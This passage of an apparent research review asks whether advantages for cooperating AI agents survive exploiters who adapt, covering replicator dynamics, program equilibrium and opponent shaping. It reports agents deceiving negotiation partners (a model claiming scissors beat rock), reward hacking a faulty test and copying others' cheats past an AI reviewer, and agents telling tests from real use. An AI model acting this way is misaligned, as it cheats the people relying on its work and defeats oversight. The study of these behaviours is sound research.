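The results in the second column favor cooperators, but they do not show that cooperation survives counter-adaptation, because no new strategy could enter. After 1,000 steps, the population consisted of some of the original six models, still playing as they had in the first match. In the marketplace, this would be like letting the least successful of today's fraudsters go out of business while preventing anyone from discovering that old accounts are for sale. None of the models' developers had built them to defeat a contract or a mediator, and Tewolde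 and colleagues leave agents trained or equipped to do so to future work.

Tewolde and colleagues gave reputation no long-run score because replicator dynamics requires a payoff for each combination of models. When partners change every round and judge one another by their records, a player's payoff depends on the whole chain of earlier meetings, and the team saw no sensible way to reduce that to one payoff per combination. The gap is unfortunate because Dafoe and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues both single out reputation as a capability that may favour cooperators.

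Its first-column scores are also poor. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Showing more of the history seemed to make the results worse, though the difference between the two versions is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

### Selection depends on who is in the running

Huynh and colleagues also applied selection to their five models, and the winner depended on population size. When six agents formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. When 30 agents mixed in random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly the fair share.

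Within one group, the agent that contributes least always keeps the most, even if the group fails as a result. In a larger population, agents also compete with members of other groups, so an agent that ruins its own group falls behind. Huynh and colleagues found that this switch happened at a population of only seven or eight agents. Removing one of the candidate models could also change the winner, so adding a model that nobody has built yet presumably could too.

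Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a larger pool of strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under each of three kinds of prompt. In simulated populations of twelve agents, those with higher payoffs reproduced more often until one type had taken over. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type won most often for the other two.

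Cooperators did much worse when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. The aggressive type then won between 52% and 77% of the time, but a type that makes up two thirds of a population would win 67% of the time by chance. The errors and the bad start therefore mostly removed the cooperators' advantage and gave the aggressive type at most a modest one.

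One of the three prompts, which had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies, narrowed the cooperators' lead for every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive strategies' average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of the cooperative strategies' payoff, and the share of runs they won from an equal start rose from 2% to 23%. This may not mean that a more careful model is a better exploiter.

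The payoffs suggest that Claude's "aggressive" strategies had largely stopped exploiting anyone after the rewriting, so their victories are weak evidence that exploitation had become more successful. In this game, the two players together earn 6 points per round from mutual cooperation, 5 from one-sided exploitation and 2 from mutual defection. After the rewriting, an aggressive strategy and a cooperative one together earned about 5.59 points per round, which is possible only if both cooperated in at least 59% of rounds. The cooperative side's payoff in these matches also rose, from 1.89 to 2.77.

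Other experiments are less encouraging. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents that pass on strategies culturally and found that newer models made outcomes worse. Huynh and colleagues cite work by Celiktemel and colleagues in which the agents' prompts evolved, so new behaviour could appear. Selection on individual success led to defection, while selection between groups kept the prompts cooperative.

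### Agents that read each other's programs

Agents can also change their strategies while the types under selection stay the same. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play on their behalf. Each program received the opponent's source code before play, so in theory it could cooperate only with programs that would cooperate back. After each of ten matches, the agents saw the results and the opponent's latest program, and could rewrite their own.

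Language models read such programs fairly well. In a separate test with 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best model predicted with 88% accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating with a partner who always cooperates.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave their agents one of three instructions. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents could mislead their opponents wherever it helped, including in how they wrote their code. The third type was told only to maximise its payoff. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how each type did against the others, then used replicator dynamics to see which would spread.

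In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The starting mix therefore decides the outcome, and a temporary boost to cooperators could again have a permanent effect. But plain payoff maximisers took over from almost any starting mix in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

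Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the prisoner's dilemma was easier for cooperators than the Coin Game because reciprocity takes only a few lines of code. In the Coin Game, a program has to work out where both players are heading before it can tell whether the other is cooperating. If that is right, results from the prisoner's dilemma will tend to overstate how well cooperators do in real interactions, since most of these are more complicated.

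The agents are called "deceptive" because of an instruction they received, but they did not earn much more than their opponents in either game, so deception does not necessarily succeed in a stable population of them. It is also unclear how much the visible code contributed to cooperation, because the programs used their opponents' code mostly in the first match and relied more on the history of play afterwards. Ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the cooperation.

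### Opponents that learn

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one agent to profit from the way another learns. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The first agent, the "shaper", used a method called ShapeLLM. The opponent adjusted its strategy after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff, treating the shaper as a fixed part of the environment. The shaper adjusted only after 100 rounds and kept a running count of what had happened, so its training rewarded moves that changed the opponent's later behaviour in the shaper's favour.

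| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners exploited each other and earned 1 each. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. By then the opponent was earning 0.10 a round, although it could have earned at least 1 by never cooperating. An opponent that never learned from experience could not have been exploited in this way. The result resembles the Red King effect, in which the side that changes more slowly does better.

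The outcome was better in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. Ordinary learners usually settled on the worse of two stable outcomes, while the shaper led its opponent to the better one and tripled both payoffs. Shaping therefore doesn't clearly have an asymmetric benefit. It helps whoever uses it, and its effect on the other player depends on the game and the shaper's objective.

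Cooperators can prepare for an opponent that learns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two players divide coins. In each round, both players get a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands determine who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands honestly and always let whoever values the coins more take them.

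Piche and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to maximise its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that stayed fixed and did little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the large model gave in. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly.

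Piche and colleagues then trained other copies of Qwen with a method called Advantage Alignment. It strengthens actions that benefit the partner when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done badly. The resulting agents cooperated but retaliated against greedy partners. When the researchers froze these agents and trained new opponents against them, the opponents learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave them a higher reward.

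Agents trained only for their own gain earned much less against retaliating agents than against unconditional cooperators. When paired with unconditional cooperators, these selfish agents earned 50.6 and the cooperators 17.5. When paired with retaliating agents, the selfish agents earned 30.0 and the retaliating agents 26.2. Two selfish agents earned 27.5 each, so a selfish agent gained only 2.5 by meeting a retaliating agent instead of another selfish one. Two retaliating agents earned 41.6 each.

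This is the best evidence so far that a cooperator's advantage can withstand an opponent trained against it. In Go, by contrast, retrained adversaries kept finding ways to win, but there are far more ways to attack in Go than to cheat when dividing coins. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and the method broke down in all three attempts with a model from another family.

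Freezing an agent protects it against ShapeLLM, which works by steering an opponent's training, but it also prevents the agent from learning about new ways to exploit it. The protection is also incomplete, because language models adapt within a conversation even when nobody is training them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed this danger in small neural networks playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained an agent on many simple opponents until it could work out within a game how best to respond to each. When they froze this agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort it.

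When two extortionists were then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate, and both ended up cooperating. Agents also ended up cooperating without separate training stages when they played half their games with other learners and half with randomly chosen simple strategies. Without this mix of opponents, they ended up defecting against each other.

An exploiter's large profit may therefore last only while its victim cannot learn to shape its opponent in return. The 3.96 to 0.10 result could be temporary in this way, but nobody has shown that language models would behave the same way. When Piche and colleagues trained language models from several families in the ordinary way against copies of themselves, all the models became greedy. Adding older copies as opponents did not help without Advantage Alignment, so the variety that Weis and colleagues relied on may need to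 be greater than an agent's past versions can provide.

### Cheating that spreads by example

All of these studies assume that behaviour spreads because it benefits those who adopt it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that it can also spread because agents see it. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or break the instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

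Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, the rate was 94%. Nobody had retrained these agents or made copies of the ones that cheated successfully.

In one experiment, catching cheats helped less than one would expect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, nearly all of them after seeing it labelled as rejected. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, whereas under replicator dynamics a strategy that earns nothing dies out. Publishing the frauds that a detector catches could likewise teach others how to commit them.

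Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat the system had not yet labelled, but 82% copied one it had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

The habit of cheating did not always last. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, but most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

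The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

These cheats only loosely resemble exploitation, because they left no partner worse off within the experiment. But they show another way exploiters can adapt, since a trick can spread without selection or training if other agents can read about it and copy it the same day.

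### The missing test

CoopEval tested contracts, mediators and repetition, but only against existing models. Piche and colleagues trained new exploiters against individual agents that had no contract or mediator. None of these studies gave cooperators a contract or reputation system, trained exploiters to defeat it, and then let the cooperators respond.

Such a test would need a game in which exploiters can invent new strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma with two possible moves, a contract that penalizes exploitation heavily enough covers everything an exploiter can do, so an exploiter has little left to discover through further training. In the coin game, players can also lie about their hands, so a contract about how to divide the coins could fail because it relies on what the players say, and real contracts leave far more unspecified.

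The test would also need a comparison group, in which exploiters receive the same training but the cooperators have no contract. Without one, researchers couldn't tell whether cooperation survived because of the contract or because the exploiters were poor learners. Recording payoffs throughout training would show what cooperators earned before the exploiters adapted. After the last round, the researchers should train a new exploiter against the finished system, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

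## What makes an advantage hard to adapt to

Until someone trains exploiters to defeat a contract or a reputation system, the best clues about which advantages last come from cases where exploiters had strong reasons to adapt but failed, as with the chips in payment cards. Researchers have proposed several reasons why exploiters fail to adapt. Some would prevent adaptation completely, but only under strict conditions, while others just make it take more time or resources.

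### Programs that prove their partner will cooperate

The strongest protection would work against every opponent, including those not yet invented. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for such protection in a one-shot game between computer programs that can read each other's source code. They call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. In the donation game, such a program never earns −0.5, so its payoff is at least 0.

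CliqueBot, a simple unexploitable program, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Its whole program serves as a secret handshake, so a mimic can't copy the handshake and then behave differently. But two CliqueBots with trivial differences in their code would defect against each other.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and exploits otherwise. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, no exploiter can get it to cooperate.

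When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. They cooperate anyway, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If a proof of *A* exists, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *B* true. In the same way, a proof of *B* makes *A* true.
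2. Anyone who can prove "*A* and *B*" can prove each part. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
3. The programs' own system of logic can carry out this reasoning. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of "*A* and *B*" therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

With $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is provable" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves", the theorem says that

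$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } \vdash \varphi.$$

The argument still works if the programs check proofs only up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that even this limited search is computationally impractical. They worked out what such programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running them.

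One of their theorems shows that what a program does when it finds no proof can determine whether it is exploited. They paired the length-limited FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will exploit it. Swapping "cooperate" and "exploit" everywhere turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with an exploiter, so it must be the one that exploits. A program that cooperates by default can therefore lose even to one that would cooperate if it could prove its opponent would too.

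Duclaux and colleagues also applied replicator dynamics to eight programs, with payoffs twice those of the donation game used here. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation (about 96% did under a different assumption about what the programs can prove). In most of these populations, the length-limited FairBot survived alongside programs that cooperate with everyone. Selection doesn't remove those programs because they earn as much as FairBot when there are no exploiters, but a new exploiter could easily exploit them.

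Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that could prevent this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would not cooperate with a program that always exploits. PrudentBot therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, which should keep them from spreading.

The guarantee fails when programs can see only part of each other's code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives a signal that narrows down which opponent it faces. It cooperates if the signal makes it likely enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it could see all the code. An exploiter that sends the same signal as a cooperator can take advantage of such a program. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which each player sticks to one program are those of the ordinary game, which in the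 donation game means mutual exploitation.

Even a small loss of information can end cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. When programs required a probability of 80% before cooperating, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual exploitation. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The researchers fixed the level of transparency, but real exploiters would have good reason to lower it.

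The visible code also has to be the code that runs. A fraudster could show a harmless program and run another, so the guarantee needs something like trusted hardware to confirm which program is playing. A language model's reading of the code can't replace a proof. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the programs with a random string, the best model still predicted cooperation with 84% accuracy, which is high but means it misjudged about one program in six.

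### Cooperating with similar agents

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents could cooperate with much less information. Each agent sees only a single number, a noisy measure of how differently the two agents make the decision. The agent cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its owner chose in advance.

Suppose the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the difference between two agents is the gap between their thresholds, and both thresholds are 1. Both agents then always cooperate, and in the donation game each earns 1. If one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9 to exploit a little, the difference rises to 0.1. That agent now cooperates 80% of the time, but its partner's cooperation also falls, to 90%. The owner who tried to cheat earns

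$$1.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.95,$$

which is less than before. With this kind of noise, cheating doesn't pay as long as the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if agents see only one number measuring how different they are, they can sustain every cooperative outcome they could by reading each other's full code, provided the measure is suitable. Mutual exploitation remains an equilibrium, so agents still have to find the cooperative ones.

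They tested this with neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. They then trained pairs against each other, with each network maximising its own payoff. Cooperation partly survived in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff was about 56% of the way from full exploitation to full cooperation, although the networks had cooperated almost fully before they adapted to each other. Without the initial training, the pairs generally ended in mutual exploitation.

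Their measure is hard to fool because it compares what the networks would do. A measure based on shared code or a shared developer would probably be easier to fool, because a mimic could copy everything except the few lines that determine whether it ships the goods. Both kinds of measure also depend on someone reporting the number honestly.

### The option to ignore a message

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that cheap talk favours cooperation because listeners can ignore it when it does them more harm than good. A listener who always knows when to ignore messages can't be worse off than with no messages.

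Suppose a trader gains 1 by following a true tip and loses 0.5 by following a false one. Tips are then worth following if more than a third are true. If only 20% are true, a trader who follows them all loses an average of 0.2 per tip. If 80% are true, a trader who ignores them all misses out on an average of 0.7 per tip. The option to ignore tips therefore protects only traders who know roughly what share of them are true.

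People often don't adapt. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a two-option quiz. An adviser, either another person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

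| | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice towards the right answer | 89% | 85% |
| Advice towards the wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

Claude's greater persuasiveness raised the success rate of deceptive advice by about 10 percentage points, but that of truthful advice by only 3.5. The comparison is a little unfair because truthful advice had less room to improve. Still, better persuasion did not favour honest advisers here, even though every listener was free to ignore the advice.

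Claude's influence also faded as the quiz went on, while human advisers' influence did not. Listeners who keep dealing with the same adviser can apparently learn to discount its advice, but a fraudster can avoid this by opening a new account for each victim.

AI listeners can also make the opposite mistake and distrust honest messages. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knew about a "death room", and some agents voiced scepticism even about honest warnings. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94% of runs, and the rate was similar however the informed agent behaved, unless it openly disclosed what it knew. *Verification Required* (2026) tested one pair of models and found that the listener judged best when the sender had to disclose information and worst when the sender could say anything without penalty. The listener also became more suspicious as messages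 became less credible.

In theory, cheap talk can always end in what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and nobody listens. Even perfect listeners might therefore gain nothing from being able to talk. Messages can be informative, however, when the two sides' interests are similar enough, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

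An early test can also make credulity look harmless. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, only one side knew both sides' price limits. The informed side regularly misled the other, which tended to trust it slightly too much, yet the uninformed side got the better deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, for example, uninformed buyers captured 70% of the gains from trade because the informed sellers gave way to their low offers.

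Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained models to maximise their profits, which made them better bargainers and more dishonest. When they trained both sides together, total welfare fell below that of the original models. The original models had lied without benefiting from it, so their results were little help in predicting what training for profit would do.

### Signals that stay expensive to fake

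In the earlier donation game, a signal can keep mimics out if it lowers their payoff by at least 0.5 more than it lowers cooperators'. Suppose a marketplace requires sellers to answer detailed questions about their goods. Answering lowers an honest seller's payoff by 0.1, but it lowers a fraudster's by 0.7 because the fraudster has to invent the answers. If the other sellers are honest, an honest seller then earns 0.9 and a fraudster 0.8, so a seller does better by being honest.

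Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of answering by 80% for everyone. The costs fall to 0.02 and 0.14, so an honest seller earns 0.98 and a fraudster 1.36. The fraudster's cost is still seven times the honest seller's, but the signal no longer works because it depends on the difference between the costs, not their ratio. Language models have probably done this to many signals that relied on the effort of writing well, such as personal letters.

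It is much harder for exploiters to find faster ways to forge digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a number that depends on both the key and the message, and anyone can check it with a matching public key, so a signature copied onto another message fails the check. At a common level of security, the best known forgery methods take around $2^{128}$ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years. Each additional bit of security doubles the forger's work and adds very little to the signer's.

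That estimate covers only known methods. A large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used signature schemes, so governments and companies have started replacing them. A fraudster can also steal a key, or use a genuine one to sign a lie, since a signature proves which key someone used but not that the key's owner will ship the goods.

When deterrents to lying are too weak to stop it, everyone may end up exaggerating. In economic models where this happens, listeners who allow for the exaggeration still learn the truth, while naive listeners get fooled.

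### Defences that don't rely on secrecy

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, because soldiers can easily replace it. Security researchers call this *Kerckhoffs's principle*, and Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing defences follows it.

The principle matters for adaptation because much of what exploiters do after a defence launches is learn how it works, as the fraudsters did with the detector. If a defence works even against opponents who know every detail of its design, exploiters can't defeat it by learning that design. FairBot is an extreme example because its opponent can read all of its code.

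Random inspections can follow the principle too. Potential offenders can know the inspection rate, the fine and the method, as long as they can't predict whom the inspectors will check. Inspectors only need to keep that selection secret, and they make a new one with every draw.

Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters misbehaviour only if the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. Test purchases often don't meet this condition. A fraudster who learns to recognise the marketplace's test buyers can ship to them and cheat everyone else.

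Being open doesn't make a defence strong, though. KataGo's code was public, which helped researchers train adversaries that beat it. A defence that relies on secrecy can also last if defenders change it faster than exploiters learn, as email providers do with their spam filters. But the advantage may then disappear soon after defenders stop updating it.

### Early action and several targets

Bacteria often become resistant to a new drug within a few years, while most vaccines keep working for decades. Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Smallpox never evolved a strain that could spread between vaccinated people, and vaccination eradicated the disease.

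*Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) gives two reasons for the difference. Vaccines act before an infection has grown, whereas doctors usually prescribe drugs after symptoms appear. Vaccines also prompt the immune system to attack many parts of a pathogen, while a drug often blocks a single step in its metabolism. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin.

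The table uses made-up numbers to show how the two reasons reinforce each other. Suppose one microbe in 100 million happens to resist any given attack, and resistance to one attack doesn't help against another. The table gives the expected number of fully resistant microbes at the start of treatment.

| | One target | Two independent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Late, with 10 billion microbes | 100 | 0.000001 |
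| Early, with 10 million microbes | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |

Early action also removes the reward for partial resistance. If the immune system clears an infection before it can spread, a microbe that survives slightly longer gains nothing. If treatment comes late, surviving longer gives the microbe more time to reach another host. Different people also produce different antibodies, so a strain that gets past one person's defences may fail against the next person's. The varied eggs of prinias protect them from cuckoo finches in a similar way.

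The HIV drug zidovudine shows why timing matters. It routinely led to resistance when given alone to infected patients, but it cut healthcare workers' risk of infection fivefold when they took it right after exposure. If resistant strains are already common, however, early use can help them spread.

The exceptions mostly support Kennedy and Read's explanation. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved resistance to two generations of them. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one target of nine amino acids, and resistant strains appeared soon after its introduction.

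Having several barriers helps only if exploiters need a different trick for each. A vaccine against *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed fish, produced several kinds of immune attack, but a single mutation allowed the bacterium to escape many of them at once. This happened separately in four lineages. Similarly, if three fraud checks each stop 80% of fraudsters independently, only 0.8% get past all three, but 20% do if one stolen account satisfies every check.

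Kennedy and Read classified the exceptions after the vaccines had failed, which made it easier to find the weakness they expected. There may also be a selection effect, since researchers have struggled to develop vaccines against fast-changing pathogens such as HIV. The argument is still convincing, because both mechanisms follow from basic population genetics, and laboratory experiments support them. Influenza viruses, for instance, easily evolve resistance to one antibody but much less easily to several at once.

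A better test would be to predict which vaccines will fail. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, Kennedy and Read (2020) proposed estimating the risk of resistance from samples the trials were already collecting. This would give some idea of a vaccine's long-term value before its launch, and anyone judging a new capability would want a similar early estimate.

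Even a barrier that keeps working can leave room for other exploiters. The pneumococcal vaccine targets only some types of the bacterium, and other types became more common after its introduction. Kennedy and Read don't count this as resistance, because the vaccine still works against its targets. But the increase in other types reduces the vaccine's benefit to patients. Similarly, chips protected card purchases in shops, but fraud moving online reduced their benefit.

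### Applying this to four capabilities

The entries below are inferences from the evidence above. Nobody has tested these capabilities against exploiters in all five respects.

| Inferred source of protection | Detecting deception | Reputation records | Enforceable contracts | Shared conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed floor | No | No | Only for acts the contract covers | Only where breaking them never pays |
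| Option to withdraw | Yes, if users notice it failing | Yes, if users notice it failing | Before signing | Difficult to leave alone |
| High cost of forgery | Low for words, higher for physical evidence | Moderate | High, if signatures are secure | Often nothing to forge |
| Works without secrecy | Usually not | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Independent barriers | Possible | Possible, with separate sources | Possible, with deposits | Rarely |

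Detecting deception is probably the least durable of the four, because deceivers can keep improving against a typical detector until it no longer protects cooperators, as can happen in McNally and Jackson's model. A detector should last longer if it combines unrelated evidence, checks things that are hard to fake and acts before the buyer pays.

The advantage from reputation records should last longer, because an exploiter has to behave well to earn a good record. But trades differ in size, so a fraudster could complete ten honest trades at a tenth of the usual size, earning 0.1 on each, and then exploit one full-sized trade for 1.5. Weighting each record by the value of the trades would prevent this, but fraudsters could still buy accounts from honest sellers.

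Contracts probably offer the strongest protection against fraud, because a large enough payment removes the temptation to exploit. They did well in CoopEval, but CoopEval did not train exploiters to defeat them. Such exploiters would probably take advantage of whatever the contract leaves out, or disappear before anyone can make them pay. A deposit held by a third party would help when exploiters disappear, but it would not fix gaps in the contract.

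Conventions can be the most durable advantages, but only where nobody gains by breaking them. Even a clever driver gains nothing by using the wrong side of the road. A convention of trusting anyone who uses a certain greeting is a secret handshake, and it would probably fail in the same way.

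## Should capabilities be judged by their long-run equilibrium?

A badge that forgers learn to copy within a year can't give honest traders a lasting advantage, but it may still be worth introducing if they earn enough in that year. Someone who would dismiss the badge anyway, and judge every capability by its long-run equilibrium, needs four premises:

1. Exploiters will get the capability themselves or learn to counter it.
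2. They will do so soon, compared with the period that matters.
3. Evaluators can predict the state that follows.
4. That state does not depend on what happened earlier.

If all four are true, the transient is too short to matter and has no lasting effects, so evaluators need to know only the predicted equilibrium.

Early results can mislead. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI, and compares how much one more unit of investment achieves on each side. The defender may start with the advantage, but attackers can also gain by degrading the defender's AI. The more AI the defender has deployed, the more there is to degrade, so the defender's own investment can shrink its advantage.

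An early test can also make a defence look worse than it is. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the attacker decides how much effort to make after seeing how the defender has invested. When attack costs were very low, the defender's best strategy was to spend extra only on faster repair. Compared with a defender who couldn't speed up repairs, this reduced the expected time that the system was compromised from 0.79 to 0.30, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Faster repair also gives attackers less reason to invest in attacks, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a test against a fixed attacker.

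### Will exploiters adapt?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture* holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical calculator, which he envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe argued that competition adds pressure, because a group with an advantageous technology eventually forces others to adopt it or lose their resources.

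Bans could keep a capability away from exploiters. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Software that helps fraudsters meets none of these conditions, so it is safer to assume that exploiters will get most digital capabilities.

But exploiters can have a capability without being able to defeat it. Fraudsters can use digital signatures too, but this doesn't help them forge anyone else's. Some capabilities even do more good when rivals have them. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* gives the example of AI that finds mutually beneficial deals, which would benefit a country even if its rival used the same system.

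*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that defenders may be able to rely on having better models than malicious users while a field is still advancing. Near a performance ceiling, that lead disappears, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. This supports judging mature technologies by their long-run equilibrium.

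The standard of judging capabilities by their long-run equilibrium would still hold if exploiters never adapted, because the effect at launch would then also be the long-run effect. The standard depends more on its other premises than on the premise that exploiters adapt.

### Temporary boosts with permanent effects

Without deceivers, cooperators in McNally and Jackson's model spread only if they make up more than 12.5% of the population, because they mistakenly help defectors 20% of the time. If *x* is the cooperators' share, the payoff gap is

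$$f_C - f_H = 0.8x - 0.1.$$

At 10% the gap is −0.02 and cooperators die out. At 15% it is +0.02 and they take over.

Now suppose 10% of traders are honest when the marketplace introduces a perfect detector. The gap becomes *x*, so honest traders spread. Later the fraudsters defeat the detector completely, and honest traders go back to making mistakes 20% of the time.

| How long the detector works | Honest share when it fails | Final honest share | Final average payoff |
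|---|---|---|---|
| Never introduced | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 units of time | 12.2% | 0% | 0 |
| 2.5 units of time | 12.9% | 100% | 1 |
| 3.8 units of time | 15% | 100% | 1 |

After the boost to 15%, honest traders need about 20 more units of time to reach half the population. By then the detector has been useless for most of that time. An evaluator who tested the detector then would find no effect on anyone's ability to spot fraud, even though honest trade would have disappeared without it.

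A supporter of the long-run standard could correctly reply that the detector passes, since introducing it leads to full cooperation in the long run. But to know this, the evaluator needs facts about the transient, namely how many traders were honest at launch and how long the detector worked. The evaluator therefore can't apply the standard by looking only at where exploiters' abilities end up.

Another reply is that a population's starting point eventually stops mattering. If traders sometimes change strategy at random, enough of them will someday switch at once to push the population across the threshold, in either direction. With 1,000 traders, starting cooperation would take about 125 exploiters turning honest at the same time, while ending it would take about 875 honest traders turning to fraud. So over an immense period the population would be cooperative most of the time, wherever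 it started. But if each trader independently had a 1% chance of switching in a given round, even 125 simultaneous switches would practically never happen. Veller and colleagues found that in large populations under strong selection, the long-run equilibrium can take too long to reach to be relevant.

The permanent effect depends on what the fraudsters learn. If they learn to get help from honest traders more than two thirds of the time, fraud is more profitable than honest trading whatever the mix of the two, and cooperation collapses however large the earlier boost was. A temporary advantage has lasting effects only if more than one outcome is stable after adaptation.

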